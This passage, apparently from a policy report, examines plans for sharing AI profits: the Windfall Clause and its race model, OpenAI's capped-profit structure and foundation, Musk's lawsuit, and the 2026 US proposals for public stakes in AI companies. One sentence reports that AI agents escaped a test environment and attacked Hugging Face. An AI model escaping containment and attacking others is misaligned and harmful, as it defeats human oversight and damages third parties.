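These measures would greatly reduce the imbalance in legal budgets, but they would be less effective against a company that can change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that one of the most powerful organisations in the world might bribe or threaten lawmakers and judges. The company's home government would be best placed to stop it, but might prefer to tax the windfall for its own citizens.

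### Investors and managers

The clause could steer investment towards companies that have not signed it, because if two AI companies look equally promising, the one that keeps all its profits is worth more to investors. O'Keefe and colleagues say that the clause may not be worth pursuing if this problem proves unavoidable. Their best answer is to let the company sell new shares whose claim on windfall profits ranks ahead of the recipient's. This reassures new investors at the public's expense. If these exempt shares grow to nine tenths of the total, the clause covers only a tenth of the profits.

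Larks worried more about the power the clause could give managers. Normally a chief executive who owns 10% of a company can freely spend 10% of its profits, and the rest belongs to other shareholders, including pension funds. If the executive also decides where the donations go, the clause moves money from those shareholders into the executive's control. In the $2.4 trillion example, a 10% owner would have $240 billion a year without the clause, and about $215 billion plus influence over another $251 billion with it. The executive couldn't spend the donations on personal luxuries but could spend them on political causes, which would give rivals who hate those causes another reason to race.

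The 2020 report proposed sending the money to an independent body, but Larks argued that because nobody had set one up, managers would in practice have great freedom to design it. Larks proposed naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company.

### A model of the race

The clause could calm a race or intensify it, depending on how companies feel about losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to an earlier mathematical model of competition between AI developers. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

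Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. For each company, winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a rival winning without one is worth 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its closest rival can expect 0.2 from losing (half of 0.4). The rival would therefore be willing to cut its own safety to as little as 0.2 to win, which is just enough to catch up with the leader. If the leader were any safer, the rival would overtake it. So the leader stops at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

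Now suppose every company has pledged half of the prize to good causes, and each values donated money at 0.8, no matter who wins. Losing is now worth 0.65 instead of 0.5, because the loser values the donated half more than a rival's profits. Winning is worth 0.9. The rival has less to gain by cutting corners, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.72 and still win.

| | No clause | Half pledged to causes everyone values | Half pledged, winner directs the spending |
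|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 28% | 69% |
| Expected payoff to the winner | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Expected payoff to the loser | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The winner gives away half of its prize, but its expected gain is still higher because it is much more likely to have a prize. In the published model, the clause never makes development less safe. In the worst case, where companies consider the donations as bad as a disaster, it has no effect on safety.

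That result assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally, which Larks disputes. The last column instead assumes that the winner values its donations as highly as profit, while the loser values them at only 0.2 because it fears a rival's politics more than a rival's wealth. The clause then makes a disaster more likely. Naming neutral beneficiaries in advance therefore seems essential to any safety benefit.

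The size of the pledge also matters. Under the 2020 table, a company with profits of 2% of world output would give away only about 10% of those profits. If the money goes to causes that everyone values, a pledge of that size lowers the chance of disaster in this example from 60% to 56%.

Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In their main example, two companies do not yet know which is more capable, and the chance of disaster is about 23%. Pledging the entire prize would remove that danger, and both companies would gain from doing so if they consider the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. With five companies, their formulas give a 45% chance of disaster and raise that limit to 67%.

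They also argue that companies would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. A leader with a narrow lead would want to stay, because the clause makes it safer. But by the same formulas, the leader in the two-company example is far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause about 56% of the time. Such a leader would gain nothing in return for its donations and would rather leave. The commitment problem is therefore worst when one company is far ahead of the others, which is also when a windfall seems most likely.

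### Agreement among rivals

Bova and colleagues avoid free riding by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company has to worry about being the only one paying. But an agreement among all the competitors in an industry may break competition law.

O'Keefe and colleagues play down the antitrust risk. They note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint social responsibility schemes can do good without harming competition. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies formed an informal "5 percent club" whose members gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. In the model, however, the clause improves safety by making rivals compete less hard, which gives more cause for concern than those precedents. A regulator might welcome this effect because it improves safety, or might see the clause as an agreement to slow down. Larks thought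 that one variant, in which the windfall goes to investors in all the competing AI companies, would probably be illegal.

Companies could lower the risk by signing separate contracts with the same recipient and making no agreement with one another. But each company would then be bound even if its rivals didn't sign, so the worry about free riders would return.

### Who has signed

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In 2023, Larks knew of none that had set up a legally binding trust for the purpose. OpenAI's profit cap was an early related measure, but it limited what investors could receive and did not depend on the company's share of world output.

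The recent pledge closest to the Windfall Clause is Anthropic's. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. Together with earlier pledges, the new pledge would commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

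The plan is stronger than the Windfall Clause in one respect, because it doesn't depend on profits that may never come. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, so 5% would be worth about $50 billion. Under the 2020 table, a company owes nothing until it earns about $120 billion in a year.

In other respects the plan is weaker. The increases are at the board's discretion, and the fund belongs to Anthropic, so it is hard to see who would sue if the company changed its mind. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had not settled how their wealth-sharing plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

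### The Windfall Trust

An independent recipient would address some of these doubts. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues outlined a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, later took up the idea and in late 2024 began turning the project into a separate organisation. The trust would pay an income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income for everyone.

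The $251 billion from the worked example would give each person on Earth only about $30 a year. Starting with the poorest makes more sense, because the same money would give the poorest billion about $250 each a year, a large sum in the poorest countries.

Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body ready to receive a windfall and hold it as the property of all humanity. Its legal form is hard to choose because the trust has to survive for decades and withstand pressure from any one government. The candidates in the institute's project summary included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. The planners also hoped the payment system would be useful even without a windfall, since other donors or governments could use it to pay a basic income.

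A working trust would give Leike's imagined company a single opponent with a reason to sue, and it would take spending decisions away from managers, as Larks wanted. But it could not make any company sign the clause. The organisation has since also looked at what governments could do. IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* describes its collection of social policies, which includes retraining for workers and "universal basic capital". A government could adopt these policies without waiting for a company to volunteer.

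## OpenAI's profit cap and its foundation

In March 2019, before it had made any profit, OpenAI wrote a promise to share extreme profits into its legal structure, and its investors signed it. The promise was similar to the Windfall Clause and lasted until October 2025.

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no owners who can take the profits, so nobody can invest in it for a return. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control it, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI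 published its charter the same year.

### The cap of 2019

OpenAI (2019) called its new for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company and put it under the control of the nonprofit's board. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and any profits beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples. It also expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff, in which case nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit.

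As safeguards, OpenAI had investors and employees sign agreements accepting that the charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on payouts or on anything else where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI also left room for changes, writing in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

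The cap may have started to loosen well before it ended. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap would double about every four years and grow about sixfold in ten.

In May 2025, Altman argued that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes this argument and gives a more pressing reason for changing the structure. Investors in the two latest funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain dates.

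OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed course after pressure from Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings and California attorney general Rob Bonta. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. On October 28, 2025, with neither attorney general objecting, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold.

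### Who gets an extra dollar of profit

Under the cap, the answer depended on how much OpenAI had already paid out. Until investors and employees reached their limits, an extra dollar went to them and the nonprofit got nothing. After that, the nonprofit got the whole dollar. Since October 2025 the foundation's share of every dollar has been 26 cents, with 27 cents for Microsoft and 47 cents for everyone else. (If the company reinvests the dollar, they gain through the value of their shares instead.)

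Suppose that all the caps together came to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| OpenAI's total profits over the years | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation gets more under the new structure only if total profits stay below about 1.35 times the caps. If the first and last rows of the table were the only possible outcomes, the old promise would be worth more on average as long as the last row had more than about a 2% chance. The warrant narrows the gap somewhat, but future sales of new shares will dilute the foundation's 26%.

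The table also assumes that OpenAI would earn the same profits with or without the cap. If the cap had driven investors to its rivals, OpenAI might never have earned enough to reach it, in which case the nonprofit's right to all profits above the cap would have brought it nothing. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board, made a related point in *Built to benefit everyone*, saying that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

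Critics thought the price was far too low. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Whether he is right depends on how likely enormous profits are. Such profits would also concentrate wealth the most, and the 2019 promise would have shared nearly all of them, while the new one shares about a quarter.

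### The shares that choose the board

The foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. As the Class N holder, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote on directors.

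The foundation could therefore sell all of its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. This is useful for a charity that may need to sell shares to pay for grants. However, the foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

### What the attorneys general obtained

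Bonta's memorandum is a signed agreement. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, with a list of commitments that largely matches the one in Bonta's memorandum. The main commitments are below.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control |
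| Mission | The company has the same mission as the foundation | The public, through a progress report at least once a year |
| Safety | On safety questions, directors consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests | The foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release of a model |
| Independence | Within a year, at least two foundation directors stay off the company's board | Anyone who reads the list of directors |
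| Resources | The company provides the models, research and staff that the foundation reasonably needs, without charge | The foundation's board, which has the last word in a disagreement |

Senior company staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Bonta can hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to examine any deal that requires the 21 days' notice. This removes one common obstacle to enforcement, since his office would otherwise have to pay for these reviews itself.

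The memorandum is vaguer about sanctions. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no fine or other penalty for a breach. If the court only ordered OpenAI to do what it had promised, the company would have lost little by waiting. Both attorneys general also have their ordinary powers over charities. Delaware law makes Jennings the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". A public lawsuit from either attorney general would probably worry investors more than anything in the memorandum.

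The conditions cover control and safety in some detail, but they set no minimum or timetable for the foundation's giving. Tax law doesn't set one either, because the foundation still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. But the law also limits how much of one business a private foundation can own, so becoming one might force the foundation to sell shares.

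### $167 billion in assets and $41 million in grants

The foundation is the largest charity in the United States by assets, based on its first tax filing since the change. The New York Times obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces its main figures. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held in December.

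That ratio is unfair to the foundation, which began 2025 with about $14 million and did not receive its stake until late October. Its grants for the year came to almost three times the money it had in January. The foundation also can't sell its shares easily, because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange. It would have to find private buyers, who might demand a discount if it tried to sell a lot at once.

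Spending in 2026 is a better test. The foundation approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The approvals match the $1 billion Taylor had suggested spending that year on disease research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience" (protection against harm AI might do). Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that the foundation's fund for community groups had added $9.5 million in June, with another $50 million planned by the end of the year.

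A billion dollars is a large sum for a foundation that gave away under $8 million in 2024, but it is only 0.6% of what the foundation held at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the foundation had announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, without a deadline. At $1 billion a year, meeting that commitment would take until about 2050. The pace may well pick up, since new foundations usually start slowly because they have to hire people who can choose good grants.

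Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported that nearly all of the 2025 grants went to 208 nonprofits across the United States, for purposes such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans. These may be good causes, but they do little for people in Malawi. The medical research could help people in many more places, particularly if the foundation carries out its plan to fund open health data.

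### The same people on both boards

Most criticism of the new structure concerns who exercises the foundation's control over the company. The foundation had 11 directors by October 2026, and nine of them also sat on the company's board. If those nine concluded as foundation directors that the company was neglecting its mission, they would have to overrule themselves or remove themselves from the company's board.

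The second director who serves only the foundation, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), by campaigners who had written to Bonta about the deal, judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap is a real advantage when those two goals agree, but the foundation's separate control is mainly useful when they conflict.

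Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and called the foundation's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, but almost all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. The legal power to remove a chief executive gives a board much less control if employees and investors can leave and take the company's value with them.

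The campaigners also object to the directors' outside interests. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor runs the AI company Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. A director who gains from a contract is a poor judge of whether it serves humanity, though these interests don't prove that OpenAI paid too much or that any director acted improperly.

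The memorandum does require conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board. That board decides which of its own directors count as independent, and OpenAI has listed Taylor and D'Angelo among them.

The campaigners' complaint that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement seems weaker, because the legally binding version is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the memorandum keeps in force. Jennings's office describes that mission as including "safe development and distribution", and the directors' duty to put safety first is a separate condition. The campaigners make a better argument when they note that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, since the directors need staff to carry out that duty.

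Bonta and Jennings both defended the deal. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". Jennings stressed that OpenAI had agreed to prioritise safety. Their strongest defence is probably that OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

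### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024 to undo the change. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts, and end the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that he had supported creating a for-profit arm. They also said he was trying to hurt a competitor, since he had started his own AI company, xAI, before suing.

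After a three-week trial in May 2026, an advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal, but the jury's finding will be hard to overturn because the judge thought the evidence for it was substantial.

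OpenAI won, but the case leaves open whether its founders ever made a promise that a court could enforce. It also shows why a promise that erodes over many years can be hard to enforce. The jury's finding meant that Musk had known for more than three years about the conduct he complained of. Someone who sues at the first small change may have little harm to show, but by the time the harm is obvious, it may be too late to sue.

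### The share listing and the investigations

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing the work still needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A listing would let the foundation sell shares at a public price, which would remove its best excuse for spending slowly. It would also bring in many more shareholders who want profits and may not realise that a charity chooses the board. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI disclose those risks in full.

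State and federal officials are investigating OpenAI, mostly over matters other than its profit cap and foundation. Forty-two state attorneys general are looking at user safety, personal data and the treatment of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*), and OpenAI says it is cooperating. In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents and privacy. A House committee is examining Altman's business interests.

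Bonta's office has come closest to enforcing the 2025 conditions. By July 2026, it had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, and in September it said it was looking into an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No official appears to have taken OpenAI to court for breaking the memorandum.

### What it cost to change the promise

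The cap was easy to agree to in 2019, when OpenAI had about 100 employees and a hundredfold return was a remote prospect. By 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion and needed far more capital, so the same cap could keep a great deal of money from investors. This is an almost textbook commitment problem, because the investors who had signed the agreement stood to gain from dropping the cap, and the people it was meant to benefit were not parties to the agreement.

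OpenAI's case differs from an ordinary broken pledge because the attorneys general had a legal duty to represent the people the pledge was meant to benefit. They did not save the cap, but they required OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control and give it a stake worth about $130 billion before they would let the deal go ahead. They had this leverage because OpenAI wanted their agreement before it restructured. Now that the deal is done, they have to detect a breach and prove it in court, which is much harder.

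The foundation's 26% stake may be easier to preserve than the cap was. Investors who buy shares today know that the foundation owns part of the company, and OpenAI will never suddenly have to hand over trillions of dollars that its shareholders had hoped to receive. The weaker promise is now how the foundation will use the money, because its directors can spend it slowly and nobody outside has a clear right to make them hurry.

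## Public ownership of AI companies: the American proposals of 2026

OpenAI's foundation got its shares through a negotiation between the company and two attorneys general. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in June 2026 would go further and require every large AI company to hand over part of its stock. President Donald Trump prefers that companies give shares voluntarily. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper in April, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed relying mainly on taxes in an essay in June.

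| | How the public gets shares | Who votes them | Who receives the money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Companies must issue new shares until a public fund holds 50% | A federal commission of seven | People in the United States, as cash or services | Introduced, not law |
| Trump administration | Companies volunteer them | Undecided | Undecided: children's savings accounts or all households | Talks, no announced deal |
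| OpenAI's paper | Government and companies work out how to fill a fund | Not settled | Every citizen | Exploratory idea |
| Amodei's essay | No public shareholding; taxes pay for income support | Nobody | People whose work AI replaces, and perhaps everyone through savings accounts | Proposal |

### What the Sanders bill would require

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue new shares to a public wealth fund until the fund owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company, so the OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%. A company that handed over too few shares would owe the fund 60% instead of 50%.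 Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

The bill treats the transfer as a tax because the Constitution forbids the government to take property without compensation. Supporters writing for the LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. They argue that Congress could likewise collect a tax in shares. But Congress, unlike a state, must divide any direct tax on property among the states by population under the Constitution. Opponents would probably argue that the transfer is such a tax, whatever the bill calls it.

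A commission of seven would vote the shares and appoint representatives to company boards. It would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its representatives could put these goals ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any decision but could not pass one if every other shareholder opposed it. Many shareholders don't vote, however, so the fund would usually win. OpenAI might be an exception. The bill would give the fund half of every class of stock, which seems to include the Class N shares, whose holders choose OpenAI's directors. The fund and the foundation would then each hold half of that class, and neither could appoint a director without the other's agreement.

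The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. No more than four could belong to one party. Sanders calls the lists bipartisan, but a party that controlled both chambers would choose every name on them, including those from outside the party.

### What each resident would receive

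Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The companies are worth $14 trillion in total, and the transfer does not change that.
- The fund pays out 5% of its value each year and costs nothing to run.
- All of the money goes out as cash, in equal shares, to about 342 million residents.

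The table changes only the size of the stake. People in the industry have talked about 1% to 5%, according to Axios (2026).

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Paid out each year | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| 5% | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
| 1% | $140 billion | $7 billion | $20 |

Even the $1,023 depends on the fund having enough cash. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their income instead of paying dividends. If dividends came to 0.5% of the companies' value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or $102 per resident. It could sell shares to raise the rest, but under the bill no payout may require a sale, and each sale would reduce the public's votes. Congress would also have to approve the spending and could put the money into housing or health care instead.

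Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if their value fell by half, the payments would also fall by half.

### The voluntary plans

Altman pitched the idea of a public stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). Trump publicly took up the idea in June 2026, and his cabinet disagreed about the details. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of savings account for children. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a public wealth fund.

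OpenAI has offered the government 5% of its stock, a stake that Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. If 5% of that were paid out each year, each resident would receive about $6 annually. OpenAI also suggested that Anthropic, Google and Meta could give similar stakes, but there was no sign that they had agreed. The talks were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and no AI developer appears to have handed over shares since.

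The administration has not said who would vote these shares, but it may follow the model of its deal with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of Intel without a seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that the stock had since risen fourfold. A similar deal with AI companies could be profitable, but it would give the public almost no say in how the companies behave.

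OpenAI's policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), is less specific than the company's offer. It proposes a fund that "could invest in diversified, long-term assets" (quoted in Futurism), both in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Policymakers and AI companies would decide together where the money comes from, which is the hardest question. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". Futurism objected that the plan would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead.

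In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that fast growth would create enough tax revenue to share the gains. If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, he would consider a basic income, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions savings accounts for everyone. A companion paper, Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026), suggests the government could fund such accounts partly with shares in AI companies. It would start the accounts while unemployment is still around 5%, because they need years to grow.

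Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who support a public wealth fund, but Anthropic's framework does not go that far. As Gizmodo reported, the company includes such funds among ideas to research for its worst-case scenario and is not ready to advocate any of them.

### What Alaska and Norway did with their oil

Sanders says that public wealth funds are nothing new and points to Alaska and Norway. Both own the oil under their territory and charge companies for extracting it. Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which held more than $91 billion in May 2026. Legislators can't spend the fund's principal unless voters change the constitution, but they can spend the earnings, and they decide how much goes to residents. The yearly dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

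Norway taxes oil profits at 78% and owns shares in oil fields and in the energy company Equinor. By law, the state's net income from oil goes into a fund that invests only abroad, in small stakes in thousands of companies. Norwegian politicians have agreed to spend about 3% of the fund a year on average, roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. The constitution doesn't protect the money, but the agreement has held through many changes of government.

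Sanders's fund would have neither Alaska's constitutional protection nor Norway's long political consensus. A later Congress could change the payout or sell the shares by passing an ordinary law. The fund would also keep all its wealth in one industry, whereas Norway invests its oil money to reduce its dependence on oil. In this respect, OpenAI's diversified fund is closer to the Norwegian model.

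The blogger Cameron argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026) that the comparison does not work because AI companies are too different from the industries behind these funds. The most important difference is that oil can't move. If a company leaves Norway because of the tax, the oil stays and another company can drill for it. But if the best researchers leave a laboratory in San Francisco for London, much of the laboratory's value goes with them, and a copy of its best model would fit on a few hard drives.

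The bill addresses the simplest way to avoid it, which is to move a company's headquarters abroad. The company would still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if its managers stayed in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. But the bill exempts companies that do substantial business in their new home country, and it could not stop researchers from resigning to start a company abroad.

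Companies might have good reason to leave, because the bill would make raising money expensive. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund and half by private shareholders. If it raises $10 billion from a new investor, it is worth $110 billion. The fund still owns half, now worth $55 billion, and the new investor owns $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders are left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. For them to break even, the $10 billion would have to add $20 billion to the company's value. AI companies raise enormous sums for computing, so this dilution could matter more to them than the original transfer.

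AI companies are still harder to move than their software. Companies can't move their data centres abroad, and the United States has most of the investors and many of the best customers. Few companies would leave to avoid giving up a 1% stake. A 50% stake that also doubles the return a new investment must earn is much more likely to drive companies abroad, especially start-ups that could choose another country from the beginning.

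### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates that company strictly. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion. An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), supports Sanders's goals but warns that public ownership would give the state a reason to remove regulation.

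The government's conflict between regulating AI companies and profiting from them grows with its stake. Suppose a regulator holds back a dangerous model and the delay lowers the value of AI companies by 10%. A public fund with 1% of the $14 trillion industry would lose $14 billion. Sanders's fund, with 50%, would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Voters would see the smaller payment but might never know what harm the delay had prevented.

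Soon after officials discussed taking stakes in AI companies in 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic. The Commerce Department, which Lutnick runs, administers such controls. If it had also been responsible for a fund that owned shares in Anthropic, it would have been restricting a company it had invested in.

Sanders's bill partly addresses the government's financial conflict of interest by giving the votes to a commission that must consider public safety. With half the votes, the commission could stop a reckless decision even where no regulator had the power to intervene. Wilkins and Tucker, in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), also argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. A passive stake like the one in Intel looks worse on this point, because the government would have the financial conflict without the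 control.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the bill would also weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but an owner of half of each has little to gain when one takes customers from another. Price cuts would lower the value of the whole fund. Norway avoids most of this problem by investing abroad, in companies that other governments regulate. The United States can't do the same and still own stakes in the leading AI companies, since most of them are American.

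### Insurance for the companies, or a claim on their wealth

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own a stake in them as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. This is plausible because shareholders gain by giving away 5% of a company if that prevents rules that would cut its value by more than 5%. A government that owns shares might also be less willing to let the company fail.

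This explanation fits OpenAI, which has offered shares, better than it fits Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake, and Amodei's essay calls for the government to have the power to block the release of unsafe models. Sanders's version would be poor insurance for any company, since the companies would give up half their stock and half the votes. His bill also bans using the fund to rescue failing companies.

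Supporters of a large stake reply that no other claim on the companies would raise enough money. Like the Windfall Clause, a tax on profits could raise little for years from a company that reinvests its income, while a public fund would own part of the company's growing value from the start. The $350 billion yearly payout Sanders's office has in mind is more than three quarters of what the federal corporate income tax raised from all companies in 2025.

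The reply is right about timing but overstates the difference in how much the public would receive. A 50% tax on profits would eventually collect as much of a company's profits as a 50% stake, without giving the government a vote on how the company is run. The capital gains tax that Amodei mentions could also collect from shareholders who sell before the company makes a profit. Ownership has a practical advantage, though, because a company can use accounting to reduce its taxable profits but not the public's shares.

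### Popular, but not law

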